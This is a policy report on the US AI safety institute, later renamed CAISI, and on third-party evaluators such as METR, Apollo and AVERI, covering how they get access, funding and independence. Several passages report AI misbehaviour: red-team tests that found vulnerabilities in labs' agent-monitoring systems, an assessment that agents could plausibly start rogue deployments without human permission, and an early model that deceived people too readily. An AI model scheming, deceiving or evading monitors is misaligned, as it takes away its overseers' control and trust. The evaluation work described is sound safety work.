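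Elizabeth Kelly came from the White House to direct the institute. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists the senior staff who joined her, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had led alignment work at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. At the retreat, someone thanked the team for giving up industry salaries. Reich objected that they were working in "the distinctively authoritative and legitimate institutions of democratic government" on the most consequential technology of the century, and asked whether they would have preferred a startup. A government with little money can still recruit people who value that authority and legitimacy.

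Reich did not take part in the original negotiations, but he believes that companies were easy to persuade. Their own staff knew that the models might help attackers. If a government body tested a model first, the company could say that it was not judging its own work, and it might be better protected if a disaster led to lawsuits. No company had left the arrangement by the time he spoke, in March 2025. The same incentive worried him, because companies and the public could come to treat a few narrow tests as a safety certificate, even though the institute's staff kept saying that they did not certify anything.

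Reich also describes how the institute came to focus on weapons and cyberattacks. In the mid-2010s, people who feared that advanced AI could destroy humanity talked about existential risk, but this had little effect on officials. Some of them began to talk about catastrophic risk instead, and to show national security officials how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. This got officials' attention, and later work kept the same focus. Reich could not name anyone who planned the change, so it may be a pattern he saw afterwards rather than a strategy. If he is right, the founders had given the institute a security purpose before Donald Trump returned to office, which made the institute easier for the next administration to keep.

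### What changed in June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office. The AI Safety Institute kept its name for months while its staff waited for changes. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that a draft press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

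US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the change sound like a break with the past. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Its mission now included comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for back doors in foreign systems, and guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

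Most of the institute's daily work continued after it was renamed CAISI. It stayed inside NIST, kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, and reached agreements with more companies. It had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and by June 2026 Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Christiano was still head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from industry and lawmakers of both parties. He was writing for an advocacy group that wants AI oversight, so he had reason to interpret the news hopefully.

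The priorities shifted more slowly, towards helping people adopt AI. In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its aims include promoting industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*). In March it agreed to help federal agencies assess the AI tools they buy (Smith 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). A body that tests models for dangerous abilities can also do this work, since the skills overlap, but CAISI has about $10 million a year, so every new task competes with testing for money.

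Much larger changes, mostly unrelated to the mission statement, came in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In May the Commerce Department removed details of three of the testing agreements from its website without explanation.

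In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so the public no longer learns most of what CAISI finds when it tests American models. The halt may not have been complete, since the website of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. CAISI also continues to issue guidance. NIST's news pages include a draft on how to measure whether AI makes people more capable of a task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

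The long name on that website is the body's third. In late September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, and CAISI became CAISSI. Under the order, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one for now (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). CAISSI's tasks stayed much as Lutnick had announced them.

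### Early access under the June 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, with AI executives invited to the White House, but abruptly postponed it. Trump said he did not want the government to slow innovation. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the two texts. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some people in industry had pressed for 14, and the final order allowed 30. The final order also included the commerce secretary among the officials to be consulted.

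The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
- The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
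- A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government may then choose together which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems first.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as the basis for a compulsory licence. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does.

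The order does not mention CAISI, and it includes the commerce secretary only as someone to consult, through the director of NIST. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the assessments to build on CAISI's existing tests and agreements, and Transformer relayed reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role. But CAISI's written remit covers unclassified evaluations, while the order makes the central measurement classified and puts the NSA in charge of it. On paper, CAISI therefore contributes experience and contacts to a process that other agencies run.

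Outsiders cannot check how this works in practice. The administration finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say that a review took place. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Reich's worry about accidental certificates applies more strongly here, because a company can say it took part while outsiders cannot see what the reviewers concluded.

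De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but objects to one that rests on relationships and political favour. She points to encryption export rules. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered a review, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could do something similar for AI. Hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number than key length, but a rough public threshold would still tell developers when to expect a review.

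Events in the summer of 2026 gave her argument some support. The government used an export control order to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer found little sign that the testing or the briefing affected the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

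### Attempts to put CAISI into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has led the House effort to give CAISI a basis in law. He argues mainly for continuity. At a hearing in early 2026, he said it would be "unhealthy" for every new administration "to spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk, and noted that the institute had many of the same functions under both Biden and Trump. He also thinks that regulators of particular industries need CAISI's tests among their tools.

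Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the same hearing that he also supported codification, but he wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards. He considers standards NIST's real strength and a way to spread AI through many industries. A law that satisfied both men would have to be vague about which job came first. His view matters because Lutnick invited him and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre, either before the hearing or soon after it, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* later reported.

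Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. A committee had approved an earlier version in 2024. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the bill's provisions include wider powers to hire technical experts and audits of temporary fellows, the kind of borrowed staff the early institute relied on. Maria Cantwell, one of the Democrats, presented the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead in innovation. Her Republican co-sponsor Todd Young stressed American values.

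The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's own bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. House appropriators had set a ceiling that blocked the larger figure. The bill would also commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome findings that delay a product.

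Industry support makes the bills easier to back. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, and Altman has said that working closely with the safety institutes will matter more as models improve. Their interest is much as Reich described it, and they also benefit because a competent federal tester strengthens the case against separate state rules. The broader Great American AI Act draft combined codification with pre-emption of state laws, and lost Democratic votes as a result. Bills that have not passed must start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead without Obernolte.

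### The international network and China's association

Other governments copied the British and American bodies quickly. Araujo and colleagues compared seven of them in 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Main activities | Funding as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Evaluations, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | Evaluations, standards | $10 million for 2024/25 |
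| Japan | Evaluations, standards | Unclear |
| European Union | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations | €46.5 million to set up |
| Singapore | Research | $37 million to set up in 2022 |
| Canada | Evaluations | C$50 million |
| France | Research, innovation, evaluations | Unclear |

The resemblance between national safety institutes is partly in name. Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute, and Canada had published almost nothing about its own. This looks like the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described. Having an institute gave a country a seat at international meetings. The EU's AI Office also attended, although it is a different kind of body, which enforces a law covering the whole European market.

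Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, just after the American election. According to Reich, who helped set it up, the network could be built on democracy and human rights, which would exclude China, or on the science of safety, which would admit any government willing to share tests. The argument for the second option was that every country wants to prevent a biological attack. A third option was to stay vague and decide later. Reich wanted scientific bodies with some protection from party politics and geopolitics. The network started without China, and the Senate's codification bill would keep China out of a planned coalition on standards unless China met certain trade conditions.

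The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" and "institutes", which suits the American member, which had already dropped "safety" from its own name, and members that never had an institute. The purpose also became narrower and more technical. The network can now limit itself to how to test for risks, whereas a network of safety institutes could be expected to say something about which risks are acceptable. NIST recently announced the network's list of key practices and open questions in measurement, which fits the new name. Agreement on methods is useful because it lets Japanese evaluators interpret British results, and governments can reach it even when they disagree about regulation.

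The China AI Safety and Development Association, by contrast, is a coalition of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its founders presented it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It mainly serves to jointly represent Chinese experts in talks with foreigners, and its members do their research and testing under their own names. Its name pairs safety with development, as Chinese policy generally does. It is separate from the Chinese AI Safety Network, an earlier group that Araujo and colleagues found to have little government involvement and no website in Chinese.

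A coalition like China's is inexpensive and draws on many laboratories. But a foreign government that wants to compare test results with China has no single body to work with like the British institute, which has its own testers and agreements with developers. Neither the Chinese nor the British arrangement gives the other country access to unreleased models.

### How fragile is a body without a statute?

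Founded under Biden, CAISI has so far outlasted his presidency and the revocation of his AI order. People who want to codify it in law fear that a later president could abolish it. Reich had worried that mass dismissals of recently hired federal workers might damage the institute by accident, but hoped that its focus on national security would make it as useful to Trump as to Biden. Reich's hope has proved more accurate. Congress, which gave the institute no money at first, appropriated up to $10 million for it for 2026.

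The administration could change CAISI's leadership, its freedom to publish and its role in decisions at will. In October the White House planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials into the president's offices, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that staff had been asked to report there informally. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, since advisers close to power often influence decisions privately while saying little in public.

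The British institute has no statute either, yet it survived a change of governing party and ended up with a larger budget. ABC News put CAISI's funding at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer, which also counted half of a two-year loan, put it at about a sixth. The lack of a statute therefore cannot by itself explain the American troubles. British ministers of both parties wanted the institute to succeed, funded it several years ahead and included its staff in their discussions. A comparison of only two countries cannot show which of these mattered most, and a future British government could withdraw all of this support as easily as earlier ones gave it.

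A statute would give CAISI a secure existence, its own budget ceiling and a list of duties, which should help it keep good staff, but it would not require anyone to act on CAISI's findings. NIST has had a legal basis for more than a century, yet the June 2026 order gave the decision to the NSA and made NIST one of several agencies to consult. Congress could protect CAISI's work more directly by requiring it to publish its findings, except for secrets that would help an attacker.

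## How nonprofit evaluators obtain access, money and independence

A few small private organisations, most of them nonprofits, test frontier models alongside government institutes. These third-party evaluators have no legal power over developers and no backing from a government ministry. They can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the developer's terms largely determine how much the public learns.

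### What each side offers

A developer controls almost everything an evaluator needs, including the model, time with it before release, and records of how the company trains it and uses it internally. The developer usually has some control over publication too, because access comes with a duty of confidentiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers mostly grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, developers also initiate the assessments, engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results.

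The evaluator offers expertise and credibility. A favourable outside report is worth more than a company's own assurances, but only if readers believe the evaluator was free to write an unfavourable one. Developers therefore benefit from having independent evaluators, although that may change if the evaluators find something embarrassing.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the test settings. But few people can do these evaluations at all, which gives the evaluators some bargaining power.

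Evaluators must also protect developers' confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions matter to developers because a small nonprofit is an attractive target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they did not access anything sensitive.

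### METR's rise

METR is the best-known of these evaluators. It wrote the template for responsible scaling policies while it was a team at the Alignment Research Center, and now studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its early access was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access for pilot tests, but that it had no formal arrangements with them yet. METR wanted to correct a belief that it already oversaw all the leading labs and would warn the public if it found anything alarming.

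Philanthropists paid for METR's growth. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times what Congress appropriated for CAISI for all of 2026.

METR's website lists donors including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR has also received money from the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But the companies give it large amounts of free tokens, which it uses to run their models.

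METR's access also grew. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the same period METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made it very hard to stop.

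METR is unusually open about the terms of its report. Under earlier agreements, it had to submit certain reports to companies for approval, but this time no company could veto the public report. Until a company approved the use of its private information, however, it could leave the pilot without an announcement. Companies could also remove or anonymise their private information, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions.

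METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its willingness to admit this counts in its favour, but the admission also shows that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still depend on the company. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

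Some groups depend less on developers' goodwill. A member of Redwood Research wrote in a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official ties with developers would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence. Redwood can do much of its research without such ties, unlike an organisation whose main product is assessing unreleased models.

METR was in a harder position when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because OpenAI was both the subject of the inquiry and the source of the evidence. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, relaying a Reuters report, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report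 and removed non-public information, but that the researchers said the main findings had not changed. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for such credits itself next time, but a smaller evaluator would have to ask the company under investigation for help.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, focuses more narrowly on testing whether models scheme, which means pursuing a goal of their own while hiding it from the people in charge. Its early money came from philanthropists, including Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

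In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to release that version, even internally, because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published the advice in the document released with the finished model. The case shows that a developer will sometimes publish an unwelcome finding, but it is not a hard test of the arrangement, because by the time the public read the warning, Anthropic could present it as a problem with an earlier version.

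CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists METR, Apollo and Transluce, another research nonprofit, among the small groups whose support Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking by the autumn of 2026. The developers had publicly promised outside scrutiny after a run of incidents, and only a few organisations could supply it, which improved the evaluators' bargaining position.

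### AVERI and the four assurance levels

Miles Brundage wanted such scrutiny to become universal. He worked at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser for seven years, until October 2024. He told Fortune he learned there that companies "kind of write their own rules" for outside testing. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers and works on standards for those audits. It plans a few pilot audits but does not intend to become a large auditing firm.

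Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include:

- Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the Good Forever Foundation
- Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer
- two individuals, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator
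- current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives

Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides more than half of AVERI's money and that five AI companies have offered it free use of their models. AVERI accepts gifts from developers' staff that METR would turn down. Brundage sees these donors as insiders who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true of many of them, but developers' employees often own shares in the company they work for, so a sceptic could reasonably prefer METR's rule.

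An insurer that covers AI risks needs to check whether its clients follow its safety standards, and an audit lets it do so. Brundage has no authority to make developers submit to audits, so he hopes that insurers, investors and corporate customers will demand them. Battilana and colleagues described this kind of search for allies, and here each ally has a commercial reason to join.

Brundage and dozens of co-authors from universities, think tanks and evaluators, including METR and Apollo, published *Frontier AI Auditing* at the same time. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit requires secure access to non-public information. They argue that it should examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before release if it is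 stolen or if staff use it carelessly, and that the audit's conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change.

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of tests to a long inspection, so a company could use a superficial check to claim the credibility of a thorough one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

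1. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors test a particular system with limited access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. If the company leaves out an awkward fact, they may not notice.
2. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. They might, for example, compare a claim about security with internal records.
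3. Level 3 goes further in the same direction. Auditors take few of the company's assurances for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
4. At level 4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Kahn describes this as "treaty grade" assurance, sufficient for an international agreement in which each country suspects the other of cheating.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, partly because the technical methods do not exist. For instance, auditors have no way to confirm that a company has shown them every powerful model it has trained. For now, the scale is useful mainly because it makes the weakness of existing evaluations explicit. Many of its authors work for organisations that would gain influence or business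 if audits became routine, but they placed the best current practice at the bottom of their scale.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations, chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Its first standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. AVERI staff helped write it, and METR also contributed, according to METR's *Careers* page.

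AEF-1 sets out minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Its provisions include a check on whether evaluators work for the company they are testing and a requirement to disclose whether one of that company's competitors owns part of the evaluator. A shared minimum helps evaluators bargain, because an evaluator that refuses a developer's bad terms can point out that other members would have to refuse them too. It also helps the public tell serious evaluations from marketing. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed standard for full audits.

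The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard falls well short even as a minimum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also writes that the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, is lenient about friends and relatives, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

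Better drafting could fix most of these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* already recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Bak-Coleman's remaining objection, that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, is harder to address. Evaluators can't remove that incentive with rules they write for themselves, because the developer decides whom to invite.

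### Working inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluation lets outsiders see much more, because the evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit such evaluators, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as the first.

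Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture described the purpose more loosely, as AI safety. Neither description commits a particular sum to the evaluators themselves. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though either company may make similar arrangements with others.

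Accenture was a convenient choice because it has about 799,000 people and can supply staff on a scale no nonprofit can match. But it is also a close business partner of Anthropic, which made the choice awkward. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic 2025). PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* quotes a description of the resulting use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as "our largest ever deployment". A consultancy that sells services built on Claude would lose business if its evaluators found Claude unsafe.

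On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an evaluator should not:

- be under the ownership or governance of a frontier AI company
- have other significant commercial business with one
- accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings

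Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The AI Evaluator Forum released the letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October. Most of the forum's members are nonprofits that would compete with Accenture for this role, so the condition also benefits them. Their interest in it does not make it a bad rule, since financial auditors work under similar restrictions.

The right to publish caused the most trouble. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams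 work, and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Companies and evaluators can disagree in good faith about redactions, because a detail of a model's training may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

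Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, a day after METR published its own proposals for such arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
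| 2 | See more information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Work with access close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

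These terms are much better than those of the spring pilot, when METR mentioned only the redactions it thought highly relevant and a company could leave quietly. They also depend on trust built up over years. SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, still needs permission to publish, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's publication rights later. Until then, a new evaluator knows that its first report for Anthropic may influence how much freedom it gets for the second.

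### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI has moved more slowly. It promised embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, but in October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has, however, allowed demanding tests. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour, and on 22 October METR published the vulnerabilities they found.

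That same autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators, CNBC reported. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to such groups. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But embedded evaluators learn much from talking to staff, so even a mistaken belief that such conversations are dangerous would make the evaluators' work less useful. METR's proposals of 14 October included private interviews with employees, which would reduce that danger.

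### Are the evaluators independent?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This partly addresses the criticism but doesn't rule out funding from investors. METR reports receiving grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

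*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a wider version of the charge. It maps the links between AI companies, philanthropists and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and finds the same funders and people in many places. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which lists his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company, a donor to AVERI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that funded the companies' inspectors.

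Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether full disclosure would make a reasonable outsider trust an assessment materially less. By that test, the ties matter even if they have never changed a finding. But he does not identify an evaluation that they softened. METR has found weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the simple charge that it protects Anthropic has little support. A subtler bias, such as a habit of giving a familiar company the benefit of the doubt, would be much harder to detect from outside.

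Some overlap in staff between evaluators and developers is hard to avoid. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for a developer or trained with people who do, and developers can pay them far more than a nonprofit can. A strict ban on hiring former employees would give evaluators fewer ties to developers but less skilled staff. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise, though it still shrinks a small pool of candidates.

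Shared networks can also narrow the range of risks that evaluators look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Evaluators who share the developers' view that loss of control is the greatest danger may test for it honestly and rigorously while nobody tests for discrimination. The remedy would be to include evaluators with other concerns, since disclosing donors and former employers would not fill that gap. The Center itself, a civil liberties group, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum.

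### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Most reform proposals start with money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that this is especially risky for small organisations, which can come to depend on a single developer. The main alternatives differ in who pays and who chooses the evaluator.

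| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract (Accenture) | The developer | The developer |
| Donations (METR) | Foundations, individuals and some public bodies | The developer and evaluator, by agreement |
| Pooled fund | Several companies, or a government | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Clearinghouse | Participating companies, through fees | The clearinghouse |

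Evaluators funded by donations don't rely on developers for pay, but donors can lose interest. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic will try different arrangements in the meantime, with METR using its own money. In a pooled fund, no single company can stop an evaluator's pay after a critical report. But if developers supply all the money, they may all prefer lenient evaluators, so the fund would need managers they do not appoint.

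The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Auditors could then no longer win their next job by pleasing their current client, and developers could not choose the most lenient auditor. In American financial auditing, by contrast, a public board inspects the auditors, but companies still choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI and recommend research into other ways of paying auditors.

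Because companies would join the clearinghouse voluntarily, the developer most in need of an audit could stay out unless its customers or insurers insisted. The clearinghouse would also be under government oversight. The proposal favors private auditors partly because, it says, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But a president who can remove the director of CAISI after four days could presumably pressure a clearinghouse too.

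None of these payment schemes obliges a developer to let evaluators in. METR works inside Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks, but a bank cannot turn those examiners away. California may make such access compulsory for developers of the most powerful systems. In September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

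## How licensed private verifiers became law in American states

METR works inside Anthropic by agreement, without any official having to decide whether it is qualified. Several American states now want a say in who checks AI companies, and have turned to independent verification organisations (IVOs). These are private bodies that a government designates or licenses to check AI systems or developers against a standard. The original idea was that developers would accept private oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits. The version California enacted in September 2026 lacked that protection and much of the proposed oversight.

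### Ball's proposal

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, set out the trade in detail. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies with technical and legal credibility and independence from the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developer and audits it once a year.
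3. A certified developer gets a "safe harbour" from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. (A tort is a wrongful act, such as negligence, for which the victim can sue.)
4. The private body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw the private body's licence.

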